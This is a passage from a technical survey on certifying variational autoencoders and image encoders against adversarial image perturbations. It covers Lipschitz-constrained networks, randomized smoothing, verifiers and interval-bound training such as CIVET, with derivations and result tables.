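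Peychev and colleagues tested the method on 312 faces from CelebA with a classifier that predicts whether a person is smiling. It certified that changes in skin tone would not alter the prediction for 98.0% of the faces, compared with 0.6% for an ordinary representation put through the same procedure. Accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 86.3% for the ordinary representation. The difference in certified faces came from training the representation to ignore skin tone, so smoothing alone would have certified almost nothing. Each face took up to six seconds. They defined the changes in skin tone in the latent space of Glow, a generative model that, unlike a VAE, can recover its input exactly from the code.

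Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify an image encoder against changes in the pixels. They scale each output to length 1 and average the outputs over noisy copies of the image. Their guarantee concerns cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Let s be the average similarity between the encoder's outputs for noisy copies and its output for the clean image, and let S = (1 + s)/2. For any perturbation of norm ε, the smoothed output has a similarity to the clean output of at least

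2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. This is the shifted-Gaussian formula again, with the similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1 like a probability. If s is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, S is 0.95, and a perturbation of norm 0.25 leaves a similarity of at least 0.75.

Xia and colleagues tested three pretrained encoders on 2,500 ImageNet photographs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph. The encoders had not been trained for such noise, and the guarantees were weak. The researchers then added a small network before each encoder to remove noise and another after it to correct the features, leaving the encoder unchanged. The table shows the results for σ = 0.5. The certified radius is the size of the largest perturbation that provably leaves a similarity of at least 0.5.

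| Encoder | Average certified radius, encoder alone | Average certified radius, with added networks | Images certified at norm 0.5, with added networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 22.0% |

Attacks had to be much larger to succeed against two of these encoders. With the added networks, even at a norm of 2, the stronger of two attacks left the similarity above 0.5 for 98% of images with CLIP and 97% with SigLIP 2, but only 30% with EVA-CLIP.

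A guarantee about cosine similarity suits encoders like CLIP, whose users often compare images and captions by the angle between their vectors. It is much less useful for a VAE, because the decoder also responds to the length of the code. The codes (0.1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, but a decoder may turn them into very different images. A certificate for a VAE's encoder can limit the change in the reconstruction only if it bounds the distance between codes and the decoder does not amplify that distance too much.

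## How do limits on the encoder's and decoder's rate of change give a guarantee?

A limit on how far the code can move protects the reconstruction only if the decoder does not amplify that movement too much. Barrett and colleagues limit both by building the networks so that the decoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most a, the encoder mean at most b and the encoder standard deviation at most c. A perturbation δ then moves the mean code by at most b‖δ‖ and changes the vector of standard deviations by at most c‖δ‖. Two codes a distance D apart decode to images at most aD apart.

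These limits hold for every input and for perturbations of any size, so the proof does not need a linear approximation of the encoder. It also covers attacks that change both the mean and the standard deviation of the encoder's output. The smoothing bound of Camuto and colleagues relied on a linear approximation and did not account for changes in the standard deviation.

If the code had no noise, the reconstruction could move by at most ab‖δ‖, so it would stay within the tolerance r for every perturbation of norm up to r/(ab). With a = b = 5 and r = 8, this limit is 0.32. In a VAE, the latent noise uses up part of the tolerance, and most of the proof is about how much.

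### Bounding the probability of a large change

Let z be a random code for the original image and z′ an independent random code for the altered one. If ‖z′ − z‖ is at most r/a, their reconstructions are within r of each other, so it is enough to bound the probability that the codes are further apart than r/a.

The difference z′ − z is Gaussian. Its mean is the shift in the encoder mean, and its variance in each coordinate is the sum of the two codes' variances. Probabilities for the length of such a vector have no simple formula, so Barrett and colleagues bound them in two ways.

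The first uses Markov's inequality, which limits the probability of exceeding k times the average to 1/k. The average of ‖z′ − z‖² is the squared shift of the mean plus the sum of all the variances. The shift contributes at most b²‖δ‖². For the variances, the proof uses the fact that the sum of two squares is at most the square of the sum when both numbers are positive. The variances therefore add up to at most ‖σ(x + δ) + σ(x)‖², which is at most (c‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)². The probability that the reconstructions are more than r apart is then at most

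p₁ = a² [ b²‖δ‖² + (c‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)² ] / r².

The second bound separates the shift from the noise. Since the shift is at most b‖δ‖, the codes can be more than r/a apart only if the noise covers the remaining distance, r/a − b‖δ‖. Dividing each coordinate of the noise by its standard deviation gives independent standard Gaussians. The sum of their squares follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of latent coordinates. No single variance exceeds (c‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)², so the noise is long enough only if this sum is at least

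u = (r/a − b‖δ‖)² / (c‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)².

A known bound on the tail of the chi-squared distribution limits the probability of this to

p₂ = C(d) · u^(d/2) · e^(−u/2) / (u − d + 2)

with C(d) = exp( ½ (d − (d − 1) ln d) ) / √π. It applies when d is at least 2, u is above d − 2 and the shift has not already used up the whole distance r/a. Otherwise p₂ is set to 1. The reconstructions stay within r of each other with probability at least 1 minus the smaller of p₁ and p₂.

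### From a probability to a margin

For (r, ε)-robustness, the probability of a large change has to stay below 1 − ε. Setting p₁ equal to 1 − ε gives a quadratic equation in the size of the perturbation:

(b² + c²)‖δ‖² + 4c‖σ(x)‖‖δ‖ + 4‖σ(x)‖² − (1 − ε)(r/a)² = 0.

Its larger root is a lower bound on the robustness margin:

m₁(x) = [ −2c‖σ(x)‖ + √( (b² + c²)(1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4b²‖σ(x)‖² ) ] / (b² + c²).

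The root is positive only if 2‖σ(x)‖ is less than (r/a)√(1 − ε). The formula printed in the lemma has 4‖σ(x)‖ where the derivation gives 4‖σ(x)‖², so it overstates the margin if ‖σ(x)‖ is above 1. Anyone applying the result should use the form with the squared norm.

The equation for p₂ has no closed-form solution, but a computer can easily find the largest perturbation, m₂(x), for which p₂ is at most 1 − ε. The certified margin is the larger of m₁(x) and m₂(x).

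This margin depends on the input through σ(x). To get one margin for all inputs, Barrett and colleagues fix the encoder standard deviation at a constant vector σ, either during training or afterwards. An upper limit on its norm would serve equally well. With σ fixed, c drops out and the bound becomes

m₁ = √( (1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² ) / b

while u becomes (r/a − b‖δ‖)² / (4‖σ‖²). The designer chooses every quantity on the right-hand side, so the guarantee is available before training starts and covers inputs unlike any in the training data.

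### A worked margin

Take a = b = 5, a fixed σ with norm 0.1, a tolerance r of 8, a threshold ε of 0.5 and 10 latent coordinates. Then r/a is 1.6, and the Markov bound gives

m₁ = √(0.5 × 1.6² − 4 × 0.1²) / 5 = √1.24 / 5 ≈ 0.22.

For the chi-squared bound, p₂ falls to 0.5 when u is about 11.4. At that point the remaining distance, 1.6 − 5‖δ‖, is √11.4 × 0.2, or about 0.68, which gives a margin of 0.18. The certified margin is the larger of the two margins, 0.22. If σ varied with the input, with c = 5 and a norm of 0.1 at this image, the margin would be 0.14.

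The next table repeats the calculation with larger constants.

| Lipschitz constant of encoder mean and decoder | Markov margin | Chi-squared margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.04 | none |

Doubling both constants from 5 to 10 cuts the margin to about a quarter, because it depends roughly on the product ab.

The chi-squared bound becomes more useful when a user wants more than 50% certainty. With both constants at 5, raising ε to 0.95 reduces the Markov margin to 0.06 but the chi-squared margin only to 0.15. At 0.99, the Markov bound gives no margin, while the chi-squared bound still gives 0.13. Raising the threshold from 50% to 99% therefore reduces the chi-squared margin by less than half, so the theorem isn't limited to the low threshold used in the experiments.

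A more serious problem is that the margin is small. A perturbation of norm 0.22, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by 0.008, or about two steps on a 256-level scale. The latent attacks of Kos and colleagues on MNIST had an average norm of 2.96, more than 13 times as large. With a stricter tolerance of 4, the margin would fall to 0.11.

In the Lipschitz bound, latent noise only uses up tolerance, whereas randomized smoothing relies on noise, and Camuto and colleagues needed latent noise to get any guarantee. The norm of σ grows with the number of coordinates. Ten coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.1 each give a norm of 0.32, which lowers the margin to 0.19 when both constants are 5 and removes it when they are 10. Fifty such coordinates give a norm of 0.71, which leaves no margin even when both constants are 5.

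### Building a network with a chosen constant

The guarantee requires networks whose Lipschitz constants provably stay within the chosen limits. Barrett and colleagues use a construction from *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018). It makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, and then scales the layers to reach the desired constant. A penalty on steep slopes during training would also make the networks flatter, but it would not guarantee that the limits hold everywhere.

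The linear part of a layer is 1-Lipschitz if its weight matrix has no singular value above 1. Björck orthonormalization goes further and moves all the singular values to 1. In its simplest form, it repeatedly replaces a matrix A with

A ( I + ½ (I − AᵀA) ).

Each step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, the values round to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. The steps are differentiable, so training can adjust the original weights through them. Anil and colleagues used two or three steps during training and at least 15 at the end, because running them to convergence every time is too slow for wide layers. If the starting value is between 0 and √3, the result is never above 1, so stopping early leaves the layer flatter than necessary but does not break the Lipschitz limit.

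Spectral normalization, which needs less computation, divides the matrix by its largest singular value. This also gives a 1-Lipschitz layer, but the other singular values can remain small, and the signal shrinks as it passes through many such layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, also distinguishes weights whose stretch is exactly 1 from those whose stretch is at most 1.

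The layer's nonlinearity matters too. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it sets every negative value to zero. Anil and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network with these weight limits has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear, so such a network cannot represent even the absolute value |x|. They replace ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group in ascending order. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it never shrinks the gradient, but it is nonlinear because the order depends on the input.

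A network with two hidden units shows the difference between sorting and ReLU. Its first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. Sorting gives (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2). The last layer multiplies these by −1/√2 and 1/√2 and adds the results to get |x|. With ReLU instead of sorting, and both of the last weights set to 1/√2, the result is only |x|/2.

Barrett and colleagues give a network of L layers the constant M by multiplying the output of each layer's linear part by the L-th root of M. For three layers, the factor is 1.71 when M is 5 and 2.15 when M is 10. They leave the VAE's usual training objective unchanged. They use only fully connected layers, but cite *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) for extending the method to convolutions.

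Once the model is trained, certification takes almost no computation. Brau and colleagues list certification in a single forward pass as one of the main advantages of Lipschitz-limited networks. For a VAE, the margin at one input requires only σ(x), which the encoder already computes, and the global margin requires no computation per image.

### Results on digits and clothing

Barrett and colleagues trained VAEs with 10 latent coordinates on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The encoder mean, encoder standard deviation and decoder were each a three-layer network with 512-unit hidden layers, small enough to train on a 2017 laptop. Training used three Björck steps per pass at first, then 50 to finish.

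The estimated margins of these models, with r = 8 and ε = 0.5, all exceeded the proved bounds. This is only a modest check on the proof, because attacks tend to overestimate margins. Barrett and colleagues tested the global margin on MNIST, using constants from 5 to 12 and norms of σ from 0.06 to 0.25. They report that the bounds were positive, although their formula would give no margin for the largest constant and largest norm together.

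On random MNIST images, with a σ of norm 0.1, the constrained models had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE at every constant tested, and the margins grew as the constants shrank. Changing the fixed σ made little difference by comparison. Vanishing gradients are unlikely to explain the larger margins, because the constrained layers preserve the length of the gradient. The sigmoid at the end of the decoder does not, but the standard VAE has it too.

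One latent attack tried to turn a 7 into a 2. The model with constants of 5 resisted it better than the standard VAE at each perturbation size, although larger perturbations worked better against both. A maximum damage attack with a norm of up to 3 spoiled the standard VAE's reconstructions but not those of a constrained model. This resistance is only an empirical result, because a norm of 3 is far outside the certified margins.

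Lowering the constants raised the estimated margins but worsened the reconstructions, whose average log-likelihood on the test set dropped. Barrett and colleagues found constants between about 5 and 10 useful. Below 5 the reconstructions degraded too much, and above 10 the models were about as robust as a standard VAE. With a σ of norm 0.1, the certified margin falls from 0.22 to 0.05 as the constants increase from 5 to 10.

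Certifying r = 8 against a perturbation of norm 3 would require ab to be at most 8/3, even without noise. If a and b were equal, each could be at most about 1.6, well below the useful range.

### Why the bounds are loose

Barrett and colleagues defend the gap between the proved and estimated margins by arguing that Lipschitz limits give loose bounds in other applications too, and that some looseness may be unavoidable because a guarantee that holds before training is such a strong requirement. They recommend the method where robustness must be certain, even if the guaranteed level is lower than that seen in practice. This is a fair defence of the proof, but users who need certainty also need the guarantee to cover perturbations of the size that attackers use.

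Some of the looseness comes from the probability bounds. In the worked example, if all 10 coordinates have the same standard deviation, the noise typically separates two codes by only about 0.14. Using the exact chi-squared distribution with the true variances would raise the certified margin from 0.22 to 0.29, close to the noise-free limit of 0.32.

Multiplying the constants of successive layers adds little pessimism in these networks, though it is often another large source of it. In the encoder mean, no layer is wider than the one before it. If the orthonormalization has converged, the encoder mean therefore stretches small input movements by exactly b in 10 perpendicular directions at almost every input, and does not respond to small movements in the remaining directions. In the decoder, no layer is narrower than the one before it, so up to the final step the decoder stretches every small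 latent movement by exactly a.

That final step is a sigmoid, which squeezes each pixel into the range from 0 to 1. Barrett and colleagues treat it as 1-Lipschitz, which is correct, but the slope of a standard sigmoid never exceeds ¼. A decoder built with a nominal constant of 5 therefore has a true constant of at most 1.25. Setting *a* to 1.25 raises the margin in the worked example from 0.22 to 1.14. With nominal constants of 10, the same correction raises the margin from 0.05 to 0.25. The slope is even smaller where a pixel is nearly black or white, as most MNIST pixels are, and this probably explains much of the remaining gap. The correction makes the certificate considerably more useful, though it still does not reach a norm of 3.

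### Why the codes spread out

The limits also change the latent space. Barrett and colleagues trained models with two latent coordinates and plotted the encoders' distributions. A standard VAE's distributions clustered around the prior, while those of the constrained models spread over a much wider area.

They suggest that a decoder with a limited slope needs more distance between codes to reproduce different images. If two images are an L2 distance of 10 apart and the decoder's Lipschitz constant is 5, their codes must be at least 2 apart for the decoder to reproduce both. Spreading the codes increases the KL penalty, but the reconstruction term usually outweighs it. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation via Lipschitz-Regularised Variational Autoencoders* (2023) gives a similar account of unusual training examples. If the decoder has a preset Lipschitz constant, the encoder must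 either place these examples near the centre, where the decoder reconstructs them badly, or move them far out.

When codes are spread out, a code drawn from the prior to generate a new image may fall where the decoder had no training examples. In the extreme case, the latent space becomes a lookup table, with nothing meaningful between the entries.

A decoder with a small Lipschitz constant also has difficulty turning the prior into data that form separate groups. Suppose it has to turn a standard Gaussian into an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −m and m. The increasing function that does this exactly has a slope of e^(m²/2) at the midpoint, which is 7.4 for m = 2 and 90 for m = 3. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022) tracked the Lipschitz constants of VAE decoders trained on such mixtures, and found that more expressive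 architectures did not seem to help the decoders reach larger constants.

Barrett and colleagues reduced the spread by training with a β above 1. This leaves the Lipschitz constants unchanged, so it does not affect the global margin when σ is fixed. If σ can vary, a higher β tends to increase σ, which lowers the certified margin at each input.

### Certifying a decoder after training

Even if a VAE was trained without built-in limits, one can bound the trained network's rate of change within a small region of inputs without retraining it. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, do this for the decoders of VAEs and the generators of GANs, another kind of image-generating network. They compute an upper bound because computing the exact Lipschitz constant (the maximum rate of change) of a ReLU network is NP-hard.

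They allow each coordinate of the code to vary by up to 0.05 around the code of a test image. The method then works as follows:

1. Push this region forward through the decoder, layer by layer, to find the range of values that each unit can take.
2. Use each range to bound the unit's slope. A ReLU unit whose input is always positive has slope 1, one whose input is always negative has slope 0, and one whose input can change sign may have either.
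3. Push a set of vectors backward through the decoder, as in the computation of gradients, allowing every slope from step 2. The result contains all the gradients that the decoder can produce in the region.
4. Bound the largest norm in that set. This is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

Each set is a zonotope, the shape that results when a linear map acts on a box. For example, suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer computes x + y and x − y. Each result lies between −2 and 2. Their sum is 2x, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a method that kept only the two ranges could only place it between −4 and 4. A zonotope gives the correct range because it records how both results depend on x and y. Zonotopes therefore represent the effect of linear layers exactly, and only the nonlinear steps add error.

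Jordan and Dimakis measure the change in the code with the L-infinity norm and the change in the image with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes across all pixels. The table compares their bounds for MNIST decoders with those of Fast-Lip, an earlier method based on intervals.

| VAE decoder | Bound, Jordan and Dimakis | Bound, Fast-Lip | Seconds, Jordan and Dimakis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 681 | 6,300 | 0.8 |
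| Medium | 2,390 | 1,060,000 | 1.2 |
| Large | 6,560 | 57,100,000 | 1.4 |
| Convolutional | 875 | 35,800 | 1.4 |

Fast-Lip took a few thousandths of a second. For the small decoder, a bound of 681 means moving every coordinate by up to 0.05 changes the pixels by at most 34 in total, or an average of 0.04 for each of the image's 784 pixels. For the large decoder, the limit is an average of 0.42 per pixel, which rules out very little. The Fast-Lip bounds for the last three decoders are meaningless at this radius, because they allow an average change of more than 1 for pixels between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, the new bound for the convolutional decoder was 5,970, about a tenth of Fast-Lip's, and took 10 seconds to compute.

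The L1 limit also implies an L2 limit, because the L2 distance is at most the square root of the L1 distance when no pixel can change by more than 1. The small decoder's reconstruction therefore moves by at most 5.8 within the region, and the convolutional decoder's by at most 6.6, both below the tolerance of 8. With 10 latent coordinates, the reconstruction from a decoder built to have a constant of 5 would move by at most 0.8 in the same region. An unconstrained decoder keeps its reconstruction quality, but its certificate has to use whatever constant training produced.

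These certificates cover only the decoder. For a guarantee against changes to the image, the region must also contain most of the random codes that the encoder can produce under attack. If 10 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.1, fewer than one code in 10,000 lands within 0.05 of the mean in every coordinate, even without an attack. A larger region would contain more codes but loosen the bound, because more units could change sign.

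Researchers have continued to improve local bounds for neural networks in general. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) bounds the slopes a ReLU network can have in a region, then splits the problem into smaller cases to tighten the bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) builds its estimate from the individual layers and proves that tighter limits on the units' slopes never loosen the overall bound.

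### Later autoencoders with slope limits

Later work on autoencoders has mostly used slope limits for purposes other than resisting attacks. For example, Kinoshita, Oono and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network*, set a lower limit on how much the decoder's output changes for a given change in the code. They aim to prevent posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the prior for every input and the code carries no information.

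A lower limit of this kind works against robustness, because it guarantees that any shift in the code will affect the output. A function with both a lower and an upper limit is called bi-Lipschitz. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, argue that a single limit for the whole latent space may be too strict, and aim for limits that vary across it. They decode a random code, encode the result and penalize the squared distance between the new mean and the original code. On MNIST with β = 1, this raised the share of latent coordinates in use from 16% to as much as 66%. The penalty encourages the limits but does not enforce them, so it gives no known constant to use in the formula for the margin.

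*Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) likewise adds a bi-Lipschitz penalty on the decoder, in an autoencoder without latent noise. The penalty is meant to preserve the geometry of the data in the code.

*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) limits the decoder's rate of change by applying spectral normalization to the decoder of an autoencoder that detects anomalies. The limit guarantees a minimum reconstruction error for anomalies that fall outside all the ranges the model has learned, and this minimum held without exception on six datasets. However, detection became less accurate, with the average probability of ranking a random anomaly above a random normal example falling from 0.908 to 0.851.

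Xu and colleagues think the main drawback of the Lipschitz approach to certifying VAEs is that it restricts the architecture. For example, the global margin requires a fixed latent variance. They avoid these restrictions by bounding the encoder's outputs with intervals and training the VAE to keep the resulting error small.

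## How can intervals be pushed through the encoder and decoder to bound the error?

The interval method of Xu and colleagues developed from verifiers, programs that try to prove that a trained network has a given property. Researchers first had to adapt these programs to handle random codes.

### Verifiers for networks with random outputs

In *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018), Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues studied decoders that take a Gaussian latent code and, in some models, a second input. An extreme code can make such a decoder produce garbage, so they proved only that a linear function of the output, such as the brightness of one pixel, has at most a small probability of exceeding its limit.

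The proof first confines the code z to a box. Within the box, it finds a linear function m + νᵀz that is never smaller than the amount by which the output exceeds its limit. A violation can then occur only if this function reaches zero or the code falls outside the box. For a standard Gaussian code,

P(violation) ≤ Φ(m/‖ν‖) + P(z outside the box).

If m is −3 and ‖ν‖ is 1, the first term is 0.0013. If the box holds 99.5% of the codes, the second term is 0.005, and the total is 0.0063. A larger box reduces the second term but loosens the linear bound, so Dvijotham and colleagues choose the box by gradient descent.

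The theorem was tested on a neural process, a model that predicts a whole function from a few of its points, not on a VAE. For a plain VAE, it can bound individual pixels when the latent distribution is fixed. It does not directly bound the squared error of a whole image, or cover an attacker who changes the latent distribution by altering the input.

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, verified a VAE decoder on MNIST. They let each latent coordinate vary around the encoder mean by some multiple of its standard deviation. They then tried to prove that the squared L2 error stays below 40.97, the median squared distance from a digit to the nearest digit with a different label. With simple intervals, they could prove this for half of the test images only up to about 0.01 standard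 deviations. With semidefinite programming, a much slower kind of optimization that tracks how the units depend on one another, they reached about 0.5.

The larger box, like the small regions that Jordan and Dimakis certified, contains almost none of the codes that the VAE draws. After ordinary training, even a strong verifier could certify the decoder only in a small region around the mean.

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, proposed a more general verifier that can include the encoder and its noise. Applied to a VAE, the main idea fits in one line. Let M(z) be the reconstruction error for a code z, and let λ be any function of the code. Then, for every altered input,

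E[M(z)] ≤ E[λ(z)] + max (M(z) − λ(z))

where the maximum runs over all permitted codes. The first term involves only the encoder and the second only the decoder. Setting λ to zero gives the plain worst case, and setting λ equal to M gives the exact average, which is usually too hard to compute. Suppose the error is z² and the code has mean 0 and variance 1 but never leaves the range from −3 to 3. The bound is 9 with λ = 0, but 1 with λ(z) = z². For a deep network, Berrada and colleagues use one such function per layer and improve them by gradient descent. Any choice gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. They call the method the functional Lagrangian.

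In an appendix, they state a property for VAEs that the average squared reconstruction error stays below a threshold for every input in a given set. They test classifiers with random weights or randomly disabled units, and one ordinary classifier with noisy inputs, but no VAE. The method also needs codes from a bounded range, which a Gaussian doesn't provide, so one can cut off the tails or accept a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

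Later verifiers handle a single Gaussian input distribution more precisely. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits the problem by whether units are on or off. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) finds input regions that are entirely safe or unsafe and adds up their probabilities. Either approach could help with a decoder whose code has a known distribution, but not against an attacker who changes that distribution.

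### Pushing a box through a network

Interval bound propagation starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and computes limits for each layer in turn. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, write the rule for a linear layer with weights W and offsets b as

lower output = W⁺ · lower input + W⁻ · upper input + b

upper output = W⁺ · upper input + W⁻ · lower input + b

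where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The two limits swap places under a negative weight because a larger input then gives a smaller output. For example, let a unit compute 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.3, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lower limit is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.2, and its upper limit is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8. A ReLU turns this range into 0 to 0.8.

The calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. The limits are always valid, but they can be very wide because the method treats each layer's inputs as if they could vary independently. For example, if two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, their possible values form a square. Rotating this square by 45 degrees lets each coordinate reach √2, so the interval method draws a larger square around the rotated one. After ten such rotations, the true set is the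 original square again, but the computed limits are −32 and 32.

Linear relaxation gives tighter limits by keeping some of the relation between a unit's input and output. For the ReLU above, it limits the output to at most 0.8 times the input plus 0.16, as well as to the range from 0 to 0.8. Tighter limits do not necessarily improve training, though. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that methods using plain intervals currently give the best results for classifiers, despite the loose bounds. Training can adjust the weights until the intervals stay narrow.

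### From an attacked image to a set of codes

Xu and colleagues call their method CIVET, for Certified Interval Variational Autoencoder Training. For one image and a limit of 0.1 per pixel, it bounds the error as follows:

1. Give each pixel a range of 0.1 on either side of its value.
2. Push these ranges through the encoder to get a range for the mean and for the standard deviation of every latent coordinate.
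3. Choose a support set, a box of codes that holds at least 95% of the probability of every Gaussian with a mean and standard deviation in these ranges.
4. Push the support set through the decoder to get a range for every pixel of the reconstruction.
5. Compute the largest error that these ranges allow. If a pixel's range is 0.70 to 0.95 and its original value is 0.90, its squared error is at most 0.04.

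The proof holds even though the support set leaves out 5% of the codes. Let t be the decoder's largest error in the support set. For any altered image within the limit, the random code falls in the support set with probability at least 0.95, so the error is at most t with at least that probability. This is the criterion that Xu and colleagues set for the worst-case error, so t is a valid upper bound on it. The error outside the support set can be arbitrarily large without affecting this bound.

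It also reduces the problem to a network without randomness, because the decoder returns one image for each code. The fourth step can therefore use any existing method for bounding such networks.

### How large is the support set?

Suppose the mean of a coordinate can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1 and its standard deviation is at most 0.5. Xu and colleagues extend the range of means by ζ on each side. They prove that the Gaussian with the least probability inside this wider interval has its mean at one end of the original range and the largest possible standard deviation. A larger standard deviation puts more probability outside the interval, and moving the mean towards one edge loses more probability on that side than it gains on the other.

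It is therefore enough to check the Gaussian with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.5. The distance ζ must satisfy

Φ(ζ/0.5) − Φ(−(0.2 + ζ)/0.5) = 0.95.

The left side increases with ζ, so a computer can solve for ζ by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. The solution is ζ ≈ 0.90, and the support set runs from −1.0 to 1.0.

A code with 32 coordinates needs a wider interval for each one. For a given input the coordinates are independent, so the probability that they all fall inside their intervals is the product of 32 probabilities. To make the product 0.95, each probability must be 0.95 to the power 1/32, or 0.9984. The interval then widens to about −1.6 to 1.6.

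Nearly all of this width comes from the latent noise. Even if the attacker could not move the mean, the interval would run from −1.58 to 1.58. Latent noise therefore weakens an interval certificate, as it does the Lipschitz bound of Barrett and colleagues.

The box also includes many codes that hardly ever occur. Its corners are 1.6 × √32, or about 9, from the centre, while a code drawn with standard deviation 0.5 is typically only 2.8 away. The bound will be large unless the decoder can reconstruct the image from the corners too. Xu and colleagues suggest that other shapes, such as the zonotopes that Jordan and Dimakis used for decoders, could give more precise support sets.

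### Training on several support sets

Every operation in the calculation has a gradient, so training can adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce the bound. The encoder learns to keep its output ranges narrow, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the image from the whole support set.

Xu and colleagues found it useful to train with three support sets, which hold 65%, 80% and 95% of the probability. They weight each set's worst error by the probability it adds, which is 0.65 for the smallest set and 0.15 for each of the others. In the one-coordinate example, the three sets extend to 0.48, 0.65 and 1.0 on either side of zero. The last step adds only 15 percentage points of probability but widens the interval by more than half, and interval bounds get looser as the input range grows. Without the weights, this rarely used outer region would have too much influence on training.

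Training uses only the ordinary VAE loss for the first 250 batches. Over the next 250, it adds the weighted loss and gradually raises the input limit from zero to its full value. Training then continues with both losses at the full limit.

On a wireless task, adding more support sets or spacing them further apart improved results on ordinary data, but beyond a certain point the certified results got worse. Xu and colleagues suspect that very small sets make training easier without covering enough of the distribution.

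### Results on images

Xu and colleagues compared CIVET with standard training and with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The VAEs had convolutional layers and 32 latent coordinates for MNIST or 64 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over 10,000 test images. The attacked column shows the larger of the errors under a latent attack and a maximum damage attack, and the certified column gives an upper bound on the error that holds for at least 95% of the random codes.

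| Data and limit per pixel | Training | Ordinary | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0922 | 0.1884 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0386 | 0.0972 |
| | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0261 | 0.0274 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0216 | 0.0340 |
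| | Adversarial | 0.0041 | 0.0068 | 0.0167 |
| | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0760 |
| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

CIVET's certificate on MNIST at a limit of 0.1 is tight enough to be informative. An error of 0.0089 corresponds to an L2 distance of 2.6 from the original digit, or about seven pixels switched between black and white. Tramèr and colleagues needed to change 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. The standard VAE's certified error of 0.1426 is worse than the error of a model that always returns a black image, which would be about 0.11 on MNIST. At a limit of 0.3, even CIVET's certificate allows a distance of 4.6, which is enough to change some digits.

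Much of CIVET's advantage is in the error bounds one can prove. Against attacks on MNIST at 0.1, the adversarially trained VAE has an error of 0.0102, only slightly worse than CIVET's 0.0078, but its certified error is seven times as high. Its true worst-case error could be anywhere between 0.0102 and 0.0648, while CIVET's is between 0.0078 and 0.0089. Adversarial training even did better than CIVET against one of the two attacks in three of the four settings. For example, under the maximum damage attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its error was 0.0093 and CIVET's was 0.0124.

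In that same setting, the latent attack raised the adversarially trained model's error to 0.0173. A maximum damage attack targets the reconstruction directly, so it should have raised the error at least as much, but it evidently failed to find the worst perturbation.

Training for the certificate raises the error on ordinary images, by 17% on MNIST at 0.1 and by about half on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It also takes longer. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it took 296 minutes, compared with 45 for standard training and 68 for adversarial training. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the three passes through the decoder. With a single support set, training took 86 minutes, but the error on ordinary images rose to 0.0075 and the certified error to 0.0219.

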